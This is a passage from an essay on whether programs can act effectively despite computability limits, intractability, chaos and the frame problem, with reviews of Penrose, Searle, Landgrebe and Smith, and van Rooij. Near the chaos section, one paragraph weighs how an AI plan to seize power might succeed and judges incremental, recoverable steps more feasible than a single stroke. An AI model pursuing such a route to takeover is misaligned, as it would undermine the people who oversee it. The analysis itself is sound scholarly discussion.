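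If they are right, brains may be no more like computers than the governor is. That would not stop a computer from doing a brain's work, just as a computer can do the governor's work by measuring the engine's speed and adjusting the valve. They note that a step-by-step algorithm would do this job much worse than the governor does. But that objection is about how well a computer would do the job, not whether it could, and engineers now fit engines with electronic governors.

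The hardest case Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands raise is a set of circuits produced by evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best. Researchers used the search to configure the transistors on a chip so that they would steer a robot by sight. The resulting circuits relied on physical peculiarities of that chip, and worked much worse on another chip or even on another part of the same one. When the researchers analysed the circuits and wrote algorithms that should have been equivalent, the algorithms failed to reproduce the behaviour. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands find it hard to see how anyone could separate such a mechanism from its material. They may be right about the mechanism, but ordinary digital programs can steer a robot by sight in other ways.

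### Belief updates and value iteration

When there are finitely many possible states of the world, updating beliefs is arithmetic. Suppose an agent's belief gives each state s a probability b(s). It takes action a and observes o. The new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = Σ b(s) × P(o, s′ | s, a) / P(o | b, a),

where the sum runs over all the old states s. P(o, s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′ and produces observation o, and dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, use the same rule for partially observable problems in general.

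For instance, after the neighbour has cleaned the filter, the cellar program assigns a probability of 0.44 to a failed motor and 0.56 to a working pump. Suppose the flow meter now gives a normal reading, which has probability 0.1 if the motor has failed and 0.95 if the pump works. Multiplying 0.44 by 0.1 and 0.56 by 0.95 gives 0.044 and 0.532, which add up to 0.576. Dividing 0.532 by 0.576 gives a probability of about 0.92 that the pump works. A clerk could do this calculation by rote, so it is an effective method.

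Choosing actions is also arithmetic if the agent always knows the state. Bellman's equation defines the value of each state in terms of the values of other states, which looks circular, but a procedure called value iteration gets round this by starting from a guess. It gives every state a value of zero, say, and then repeatedly applies the update

Vₖ₊₁(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′) ].

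Suppose a working pump has a 10% chance of breaking each month. When it is broken, the program can rent a pump for 50 a month or buy a replacement for 200. The replacement works immediately and will still be working at the start of the next month. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the calculation is as follows.

| Round | Value if the pump works | Value if the pump is broken | Best action when broken |
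|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −50 | Hire |
| 2 | −4.5 | −95 | Hire |
| 5 | −33 | −205 | Hire |
| 6 | −45 | −230 | Buy |
| Limit | −165 | −349 | Buy |

The values in round k are the best an agent can expect if only k months remain. Hiring is cheaper if five months or fewer remain; otherwise the program should buy.

The procedure converges because each round shrinks the error. Take any two tables of values, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. For a given action, the update averages the values of the next states and multiplies the result by γ, so the results for the two tables can differ by at most γ × d. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen that gap. The update leaves the true values unchanged because they satisfy Bellman's equation, so each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less. If γ is 0.9, the error is below 1% of its original size after 44 rounds.

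A similar argument works when the agent can't see the true state. As Fijalkow and colleagues explain, rewards count for less the later they come, so a program can ignore those beyond some distant step and still calculate the best achievable value to any desired precision. This calculation always finishes, though it may take too long to be practical.

### What no program can do

Turing proved that some well-defined problems have no such procedure. The best known is the halting problem, which is determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program could always do this correctly. We could use it to build a second program that reads a program's text, checks whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. If we gave the second program its own text, it would stop if and only if it didn't stop. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't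 exist.

Several things an ideal agent would do are impossible for similar reasons. One is checking logical validity. First-order logic is the logic of "all", "some" and relations between things, and a statement in it is valid if it is true however its terms are interpreted. In a 1928 textbook, the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann wrote that they expected someone to find a systematic method for checking validity. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that none exists. Validity is only semi-decidable, which means that a program searching through all possible proofs will eventually find one if the statement is valid, but the search may never end if it isn't.

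This result applies to methods that have to handle every first-order statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that decision procedures exist for simpler logics, such as the one that connects whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". A simple planner like the cellar program's has an even easier task, because it only checks whether an action's preconditions are on a finite list.

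When the evidence is an exact real number, such as a temperature with infinitely many decimal places, any particular value usually has probability zero, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. A more general definition of conditional probability avoids this, but Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) proved in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* that no program can compute conditional probabilities for every computable model.

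The proof uses two random quantities. One is a whole number n, which picks out a Turing machine. The other is a real number whose binary digits come from fair coin flips. If machine n ever stops, though, one digit comes from a biased coin instead, and the time at which the machine stops determines that digit's position. A program can generate both quantities, because it can run machine n while it produces the digits. But computing the probability of each n from the real number would require solving the halting problem.

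The difficulty does not arise in many ordinary cases. Ackerman and colleagues show that conditioning is computable under mild assumptions if the observation takes discrete values, as a digital meter's readings do. It is also computable if the measurement includes independent random error with a known, suitably smooth distribution, because such error blurs the remote digits that the construction depends on. Their negative result still rules out a universal inference program.

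Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved the result that bears most directly on action. It concerns an agent that can't see the true state, has unlimited time, and wants to maximise its chance of eventually reaching some target. No program can calculate that maximum chance for every such problem. Fijalkow and colleagues explain that no program can even always tell whether it is above two-thirds or below one-third. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives an intuitive reason. There are finitely many states but infinitely many possible beliefs about them, so a program might have to search infinitely many plans to find out whether a good enough one exists.

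This proof requires both partial observation and an unlimited horizon without discounting. If the agent has a deadline, there are finitely many plans to compare. Fijalkow and colleagues identify a large class of problems in which a program can approximate the best chance even without a deadline. In this class, the current state, the action and the observation determine the next state, so once an agent knows the state, it never loses track of it. One example is diagnosing a fault that stays the same while the agent investigates.

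The most general ideal agent has to learn what kind of world it is in. Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that the method's beliefs converge to the correct ones whenever a computable process generates the data. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter applied this idea to action in AIXI, which weighs every environment in a similarly vast class and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Neither Solomonoff induction nor AIXI is computable.

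*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI is not even limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program can produce a series of answers that approaches the right one, even if nobody can tell how close the latest answer is. One obstacle is that two actions might have exactly the same value, and no finite calculation can always establish that they are tied. This obstacle disappears if the agent may choose any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. With this change and an adjusted definition of value, Leike and Hutter obtain a limit computable version of AIXI.

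### Why these limits allow effective action

Each of these theorems shows that no single program can give the right answer in every case, but none identifies a practical task at which every program must fail. The halting problem is unsolvable in general, yet programmers regularly prove that particular programs will stop. Effective action means succeeding reliably in varied circumstances, which is a much weaker requirement than making the best possible choice in every conceivable one. The cellar program, for example, can calculate a good plan for this pump.

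Madani, Hanks and Condon's result rules out a proof that a program will come close to the best plan for every problem with partial observation and an unlimited horizon. Researchers can prove such guarantees for narrower classes of problems, as Fijalkow and colleagues do. Otherwise they have to test how well a program performs.

The limits also apply to agents with bodies. A body gives an agent more observations, which may make an intractable problem easy, but an extra camera could do the same. A body doesn't provide a way to solve the halting problem. A person also can't find the best plan for an arbitrary planning problem of the kind Madani, Hanks and Condon studied, unless human minds can do something that no Turing machine can. Anyone who uses these theorems against machines in particular has to argue that human minds have such an ability.

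### Gödel's theorem and the powers of the mind

The computer scientist Mark Bishop argues in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* that computers will never match all human mental faculties. One of his reasons is an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas proposed and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed. It relies on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The theorem concerns any system F of axioms and rules that a program could list and that can express basic arithmetic. If F is consistent, some true statement of arithmetic is unprovable in F.

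Gödel proved this by turning formulas into numbers. In an example from Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, each symbol has a code number, and a formula's number is the product of successive primes raised to those codes, so "1 × 0 = 0" becomes 164,875,961,250. Statements about numbers can then double as statements about formulas and proofs. This allowed Gödel to construct a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, F would prove something false about its own proofs and so be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true.

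Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but a machine limited to F cannot prove it. Since the same holds for any F, they conclude that the mathematician's mind can't be any such machine.

The usual reply is that the mathematician has only shown that G is true *if F is consistent*. For the systems in question, F can prove this conditional too. To assert G outright, the mathematician also has to know that F is consistent. That may be easy for a simple system, but if F describes everything the mathematician could ever prove, its consistency is far from obvious, and able mathematicians have worked with axioms that turned out to be contradictory.

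Paul Benacerraf replied instead that the argument shows, at most, that a person who is a machine can't both find out which machine they are and prove that this machine is consistent. A person could still be a machine without having that knowledge. Turing had already observed that such theorems don't limit a machine that isn't meant to be infallible. A program that guesses, tests its guesses and sometimes makes mistakes can output G as a belief, much as a person does.

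Penrose later reformulated the argument to meet the worry about consistency. The mathematician now supposes "I am F", infers from confidence in their own reasoning that F is reliable, and reaches a conclusion that F cannot prove even with this supposition added. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the problem lies in the confidence, because being certain that all of one's own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction whether or not one is a computer.

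These replies seem strong enough to block the conclusion. Even if they failed, Lucas and Penrose would have shown only that machines lack a certain kind of mathematical insight. An objector would still have to show that effective action depends on this insight, and diagnosing a pump, moving money or persuading a supplier doesn't seem to require it.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands suggest more cautiously that minds may involve something noncomputable. They find it implausible that organisms solve undecidable problems, but they think computable mechanisms leave no room for agency. By agency they mean that a system really decides its own future states instead of passing through states that its earlier ones determine. They conjecture that organisms may exploit a noncomputable influence, which would have to be small because an organism needs consistent mechanisms to respond reliably and stay alive.

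Even on this view, goal-directed behaviour is computable. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands think mechanisms can explain such behaviour in everything from simple robots to complex animals, without a mind that makes decisions. So a reader could share their doubts about agency and still accept that a computer can select its behaviour because of the effects that behaviour will have.

### Simulated storms and real orders

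John Searle raised a different objection with his Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a program's rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers are so good that people outside take him for a fluent speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He also asked why anyone would expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything, when nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to get them wet.

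A simulated storm gets nothing wet because the simulation produces only numbers. But a plan is already information, so a program that computes a plan produces a real one. When the cellar program orders a pump, the supplier delivers the same pump as if the owner had worked out the order by hand. A storm simulation would also wet people if someone connected it to a sprinkler system. Both programs need an effector to have physical consequences, as does a brain.

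The Chinese room thought experiment assumes that the program's answers are as good as a fluent speaker's, so the man in the room could use them to order a pump from a supplier in Shanghai without knowing he had done so. Because the answers never break down in the thought experiment, it doesn't show that a system without understanding would break down in unfamiliar situations. That is still a reasonable prediction, and people can test it.

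Bishop accepts both Searle's argument and Penrose's. He adds his own argument that computers can't be conscious, and concludes that a person working with an AI will always be more capable than the AI alone. He also thinks a robot's apparent goals at best reflect its designer's. Yet he believes Stephen Hawking was right to warn of an existential danger from AI, because machines with these limits "may still pose a threat".

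Bishop worries about "artificial stupidity", especially in weapons that can fire without a human decision. He gives a harmless example from 2011, when two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print book about flies cost $23,698,655.93. If armed robots faced each other across a border, a similar spiral could start a war. The book's price was a blunder rather than effective action, since neither seller can have wanted it. But the example does count against assuming that a machine must be safe because it lacks a mind like ours.

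## Can it be done fast enough in a world too complex to predict exactly?

Suppose an agent keeps track of 100 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a road is open or a shop has something in stock. The world then has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Each round of value iteration updates the value of every state, so at a billion states per second, one round would take about 40 trillion years. Value iteration could still compute the best policy in principle, but not in time for the agent to use it.

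There are much better methods than listing the states one by one, but computer scientists have good reason to think that no method is fast on every problem of this kind.

### What the hardness results prove

A standard yardstick for a problem's difficulty is a logic puzzle. In one example, there are 100 switches and a list of conditions such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 30 is on". The task is to find a setting of the switches that meets every condition, if one exists. Checking a proposed setting is easy, but with every known method, the time needed to find one can grow exponentially with the number of switches. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for this puzzle and for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists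 believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method, though nobody has proved it.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of facts in which the probability of each fact depends directly on certain others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard. He showed this by representing a puzzle as a network, where the puzzle is to set switches so that every condition holds. Each switch becomes a coin flip, each condition becomes a fact that depends on its switches, and a final fact records whether all the conditions hold. The probability of the final fact is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could always calculate such probabilities quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly.

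Rough answers are no easier to compute in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard even to estimate a conditional probability with an error guaranteed to be below 0.5, though always guessing 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. If a program could make such estimates, we could use it to solve the puzzle whenever a solution exists. We would first estimate the probability that switch 1 is on, given that all the conditions hold. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has switch 1 on. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below one, so some solution has it off. We would then fix switch 1 in that position and do the same for each remaining switch, solving the puzzle with a hundred estimates.

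Planning is probably harder still. Tom Bylander showed in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Planning is hard partly because a problem with a short description may need a very long plan. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, 64 discs take 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, or about 585 billion years at one move per second.

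If an agent always knows the true state, a computer can find the best policy in a time that grows moderately with the number of states. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis had already shown in 1987 that if the agent sees only clues to the state, a deadline makes the problem decidable, but it is still PSPACE-complete.

These are all worst-case results. If most computer scientists are right about NP-hardness, any fast program must fail on some problems, but the results don't show how common those problems are. The switch puzzle, for example, becomes easy if each condition mentions only two switches.

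### How agents avoid the worst case

In practice, most facts have little to do with each other. If each of the 100 facts depends directly on at most three others, a Bayesian network needs no more than 800 numbers to describe all the probabilities. Cooper's result shows that a compact description doesn't always make inference easy. But if the dependencies form a tree, with no loops, exact updating takes time roughly proportional to the number of facts.

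An agent can also estimate a probability by sampling. To estimate the probability of a motor failure given a low meter reading, the cellar program could simulate faulty pumps at random, discard those that give other readings, and calculate the fraction of the rest that have motor failures. If the true probability is p and N samples remain, the estimate is typically off by about √(p(1 − p)/N), its standard error. For p = 0.44 and N = 10,000, this is about 0.005. For a given p and N, the error doesn't depend on the number of possible states. The program needs less precision than this, because it should message the neighbour at any probability below 0.9. Even 25 remaining samples, with a standard error of about 0.1, would almost always be enough.

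This method fails when the agent's observations are very improbable. If only one simulated case in a million matches them, 10,000 simulations will probably produce no match. Dagum and Luby's proof depends on such cases, because a random setting of the switches may have almost no chance of meeting every condition. They later showed that a program can approximate probabilities efficiently in networks without extreme probabilities, at least when it has few observations to take into account.

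Agents can limit how far ahead they look. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps but only 10,000 sequences of four. Chess programs search some moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting positions are. AlphaGo Zero learned to make these estimates by playing against itself. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and the program reached a superhuman level after seeing a tiny fraction of them. Human experts also use trained judgement to decide which moves to consider.

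Learned shortcuts are reliable only in situations similar enough to those in which the agent learned them. In 2022, researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by leading it into positions that KataGo misjudged. A strong amateur then learned the strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

Finally, an agent can replan as it goes. If a commuter's route has 20 junctions and the road after each one may be open or closed, there are about a million possible combinations. The commuter can take the usual route and replan only when they reach a closed road, instead of planning for every combination in advance.

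All these methods give up a guarantee of success on every problem to gain speed on problems with some helpful feature. They are useful to the extent that the world has those features, and two prominent sceptics think it has too few.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2nd ed., 2025), AI company founder Jobst Landgrebe and philosopher Barry Smith argue that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Their core argument is the same as in the first edition, from 2022.

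A reader's review of the first edition, Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), summarizes the argument as follows. Building such a machine would require software that emulates the kind of system that produces human intelligence. That system is complex and constantly changing. Mathematics cannot describe complex systems well enough for a computer to emulate them, so the machine is impossible.

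Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems, such as turbulent fluids, economies and brains, from the logic systems that engineers handle successfully. Logic systems, such as clockwork, have fixed regularities, and people can study them in isolation. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means that averages over time and space lose information about how they behave, and non-Markovian, which means that their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that machine learning has no stable distribution to learn from in complex systems, because new behaviour can appear at any stage. As an example of the difficulty, the reviewer notes that biologists have mapped every connection between the 302 neurons of a roundworm but still can't model how it behaves.

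Rapaport (2023) points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that this argument involves two complex systems, the brain and the world where an agent has to act. The roundworm is evidence only about brains, which an agent need not copy. The argument about the world is more serious, because every agent has to cope with weather, markets and other people. Landgrebe and Smith hold that for machines meant to replace humans in complex tasks, "inexact predictions are insufficient".

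Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, replies that at most they have shown a practical impossibility with present methods. To show a logical impossibility, they would need a proof like Turing's about the halting problem, and they don't offer one. They often write that no "known" or "existing" mathematics can describe complex systems, which leaves room for new mathematics. When they rule that out, they cite the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport remarks that nobody before Newton and Leibniz could have foreseen calculus either.

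Rapaport also doubts that an agent needs such good models. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have it, and Rapaport thinks what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total, even if some are of a new kind. He adds that a model has to leave things out to be useful. A balloonist needs to know the pressure and temperature of the air in the balloon, and would only be distracted by a description of every atom.

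Landgrebe and Smith deny that their argument depends on demanding perfect models. They say that nobody knows how to model, at any level of exactness, what a foraging parrot does when it solves a new problem without trial and error. This is a fair correction about the brain, but it doesn't support their claim about the world. The parrot has no adequate mathematical model of the forest either, and it still finds food. If it does so without accurate predictions, a lack of them can't be what stops a machine from coping.

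Landgrebe and Smith's argument also led them to predictions about language that have not held up well. They treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for human-level intelligence. According to Rapaport, they think it impossible even to begin collecting the data that a neural network would need to respond appropriately in any conversation. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer observed in 2023 that language models had already mastered syntax and were making progress on meaning. Rapaport thought that year that such programs only appeared to reason and plan, but he saw no proof that the missing abilities were uncomputable.

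### Chaos and feedback

Landgrebe and Smith's more specific reason for distrusting approximate models is that the results "will deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport takes this to be a claim about NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, but it reads more naturally as a claim about chaos. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, which can ruin a forecast even if the calculation is instantaneous.

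Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every day. An initial error e₀ grows to e₀ × 2ᵗ after t days, so the forecast stays within a tolerable error E for log₂(E/e₀) days. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate adds log₂(1,000), or about ten days. Adding a hundred days would require measurements 1.3 × 10³⁰ times more accurate. In the real atmosphere, errors at small scales grow faster, so more accurate measurements help even less.

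This supports part of Rao's suspicion that returns to intelligence level off, since a thousand times more computing power or data may add very little foresight. But the calculation gives no reason to expect returns to level off near the human level in particular, and forecasting is only one way to deal with an unstable system.

Another way is to keep looking and correcting. Imagine an object whose distance from its target doubles every second. The agent can measure the object's position to within 1 mm and push it by any amount. Each push leaves an error of at most 1 mm, which then grows until the next push.

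| Time between corrections | Largest error before the next correction |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 mm |
| 5 seconds | 32 mm |
| 10 seconds | about 1 m |
| 20 seconds | about 1 km |

An agent that corrects every second can keep the object within 2 mm of its target indefinitely, even though it couldn't predict where the object would be after a minute without corrections. Control theorists have proved that stabilising a system like this requires only slightly more than one bit of information each time the error doubles. The proof applies to any channel that delivers the information in time, whether a nerve or a cable.

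The speed of the feedback loop therefore matters more than the length of the forecast. Electronics has an advantage here, since people take about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, while a motor controller can make thousands of corrections per second. But a program that acts by emailing a contractor may wait hours for each reply, and a person or robot on the spot would get feedback much faster.

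Feedback doesn't help if the first action can't be undone. In 1935, Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to control beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control them and spread across northern Australia, and by the time anyone could see the result, it was too late to correct it. Replanning has the same weakness, because an agent that deals with each problem as it comes up may take a step that leaves it with no good options.

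Before a one-shot action, an agent can run a small trial, gather more information, or choose a method that it can reverse. If none of these is possible, its success depends on how good its existing model is. This makes some of the more dramatic fears about AI less plausible. A plan to seize power in a single stroke would involve many people reacting to something that had never happened before, and the planner would have no chance to practise. A plan made of many small, recoverable steps would face much less of this difficulty.

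### Is learning from people intractable?

Even if acting well is tractable, learning how to do it might not be. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that no tractable method can produce human-like intelligence by learning from data. They accept that cognition is a form of computation and that running the right program may be easy, but argue that finding it is hard.

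The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. The data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has to find a program of limited size that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would, and she needs only a non-negligible chance of finding one.

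To show that she faces an intractable problem, van Rooij and colleagues use another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of pairs, each containing a string of bits and one additional bit. Either some small, efficient program always predicts the additional bit correctly, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to determine which is true, and Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable under standard assumptions.

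Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the resulting program on new pairs. After enough repetitions, they could tell whether the perfect predictor exists by whether any program had done better than chance. This would solve an intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the fast learning method can't exist.

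Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof goes wrong by giving the method those pairs. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof requires one that works on any data that a program can generate efficiently. Human behaviour has much structure. Chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could work on human behaviour by exploiting such structure and still fail on the artificial pairs.

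Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would also rule out tasks that computers can already do. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that neural networks have learned to classify, or even with the task of telling dark images from bright ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that kind are hard in general, without checking whether it is one of the easy ones.

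One idea for repairing the proof is that people can carry out any algorithm, including some, such as those used in cryptography, whose results nobody can feasibly learn to predict from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people usually carry out such algorithms with pen and paper, and that learning may be much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. He also thinks that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" mathematically and deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable.

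His criticism seems to refute the proof as it stands. It appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless repeats the conclusion that AI systems with humans' general abilities can't be built in a realistic time.

Guerzhoy (2026) adds a more general argument in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. Physical processes on Earth have already produced organisms that talk. If producing them were intractable for any physical process, they would be an exponentially unlikely accident, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly. This counts against sweeping claims of intractability, but less directly against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour and had billions of years.

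A sound version of the theorem would still be about imitating people, which effective action doesn't require. AlphaGo Zero never studied a human game, and it won with moves that often looked strange to human players. The theorem would also apply to a robot that learned from human examples, since Dr Ingenia may use any method.

### Do the limits favour bodies?

Like the limits on computability, the hardness results apply to people as well as machines. A person trying to set 100 switches to meet a long list of conditions is no better off than a computer, and usually much worse off. Chaos also spoils forecasts, whether they come from a sailor's judgment or from satellite data. There is no good evidence that human brains have a fast method for NP-hard problems, though having one would be a real difference between people and computers.

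A body supplies observations, as a camera could, but it can also change the problem an agent has to solve. Springy legs, for example, can make walking easier to control. Evolution has also given animals inductive biases suited to the places where they live, so a young animal doesn't start out treating all patterns as equally likely. Programs can get such biases from their designers or from records of what people have done. Whether these biases are good enough depends on the task, and there is no general theorem for deciding it.

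Good enough versions of these computations are therefore tractable for many tasks, but this is unproven for others. Anyone who argues from intractability that a body is required has to name a task for which a body provides a shortcut that a program can't get another way. One candidate is deciding which facts are worth tracking, since the calculations above began with a list of 100 facts that someone had already chosen.

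## Can a program tell what is relevant without being alive?

Choosing which facts to track is hard in two ways, and both are called the "frame problem". John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the narrow one in 1969. They were trying to write down in logic what an agent knows about a changing world, and found that they had to state what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, gives the example of a lamp. One axiom states that pressing a switch changes whether the lamp is on, and another states that selling the lamp changes who owns it. People take for granted that pressing the switch doesn't change the owner, but the two axioms don't imply this. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a complete description could need nearly 100,000 statements about what stays the same.

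STRIPS avoids this by keeping every statement that an action doesn't explicitly delete. Logicians wanted a similar default within the logic, and the obvious one was to assume as little change as possible. This rule fails on the Yale shooting problem, a story from 1987 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes as one of the most troublesome barriers to progress. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. Fred should die, but the rule equally allows a version in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred lives, because each version contains one change.

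Raymond Reiter published a solution in 1991. For each fact, he wrote one statement that the fact holds after an action if the action brings it about, or if it already held and the action doesn't end it. Because waiting doesn't unload the gun, these statements imply that Fred dies, and the 1,000 facts need only 1,000 statements. A full solution also has to handle simultaneous actions, chance effects, continuous change and indirect consequences. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

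Reiter's method still needs someone to list the facts and the actions that affect them. The relevance problem, the broad form of the frame problem, is how an agent could manage without such a list.

### Dennett's robots and Fodor's refrigerator

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained the broad problem with a story in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew this, but hadn't worked out that moving the wagon would move the bomb. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions before it acts. It is still doing so when the bomb goes off, having just proved that removing the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb also goes off while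 it sits outside the room, adding thousands of items to its list of things to ignore.

The third robot fails because checking whether a fact matters takes time, even when the answer is no. An agent has to ignore most facts without checking them first.

Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, argued that even the assumption that most facts stay the same depends on choosing the right facts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is running. Switching on the refrigerator turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. A sensible agent doesn't keep track of fridgeons, but Fodor doubted that anyone could state a general rule that excludes such facts and keeps the useful ones. He also thought that almost any belief might be relevant to any other. For example, a football match on television could matter to someone dealing with a flooded cellar if the neighbour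 who cleans filters never misses a game.

Lormand calls the philosophers' objections "merely superficially related" to the original frame problem. This is fair as a point about logic, since Reiter's answer neither requires nor provides a theory of relevance. But the broad problem of working out what is relevant is the one that could stop an agent from acting effectively.

Hubert Dreyfus thought that people can tell what is relevant because they have bodies. In his view, a programmer who writes a rule for picking out relevant facts needs another rule for when to apply the first one, and so on. He argued that people avoid this regress because their needs and bodily skills make some things stand out from the start, so they don't have to sort through neutral facts to find the ones that matter. A chair, for instance, looks like something to sit on, but Dreyfus remarked that chairs wouldn't be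 for sitting if human knees bent backwards like a flamingo's.

The flamingo example shows that what counts as a chair depends on human bodies, but not that an agent needs such a body to know what people use chairs for. Dreyfus's objection to a machine must therefore rest on the regress and the claim that only bodily know-how can stop it.

### Jaeger and colleagues on small and large worlds

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make a similar argument about all living things, from bacteria to people. They start from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 distinction between small and large worlds. Problems in a small world are well defined, as in chess, where the rules fix the possible moves and what counts as winning. In a large world, clues are scarce and often misleading, and nobody can list everything that might matter. Organisms live in a large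 world. Jaeger and colleagues claim that algorithms exist only in small ones, because they operate within categories that a programmer has supplied, explicitly or implicitly.

An agent has to settle what is relevant before it can infer anything. To search for a plan, it needs a goal, a set of actions and a set of situations to search through. Rules of thumb can shorten the search, but the agent must first recognise that it is in the kind of situation where a particular rule works, and this already requires picking out the relevant features. If the agent searches for those features, the new search needs its own limits, which would take another search to set, and so on without end. A general definition of relevance won't help either, because relevant things have no property in common across all situations.

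Jaeger and colleagues then explain that what is relevant to an organism depends on its goals, the actions it can take, and its affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles its surroundings present to it. For example, a paramecium, a single-celled organism, is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. A porpoise is hardly affected by this thickness and has to deal with the water's flow instead.

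Goals, actions and affordances also shape one another. A bacterium looking for food may find sugar and poison in the same direction, so that reaching food conflicts with avoiding poison. Its actions change its surroundings, which creates new opportunities and removes old ones. In more complex animals, these changes may lead to new goals and skills. Nobody can therefore list the goals, actions and affordances in advance and have an algorithm search through them. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can completely capture the process, and compare this limit to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

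Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that nobody can list all of an object's uses beforehand, so the uses "cannot be treated algorithmically". A screwdriver, Kauffman's favourite example, can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. From this, they infer that only organisms can exploit new affordances, and that algorithms cannot achieve general AI.

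### Does an incomplete method have to fail?

These arguments may well show that no algorithm captures relevance completely, but to act effectively, an agent only has to notice enough of what matters, often enough. Similarly, Gödel's theorem shows that some truths can't be proved from a given set of axioms, but we can still use those axioms to prove that 7 × 8 = 56.

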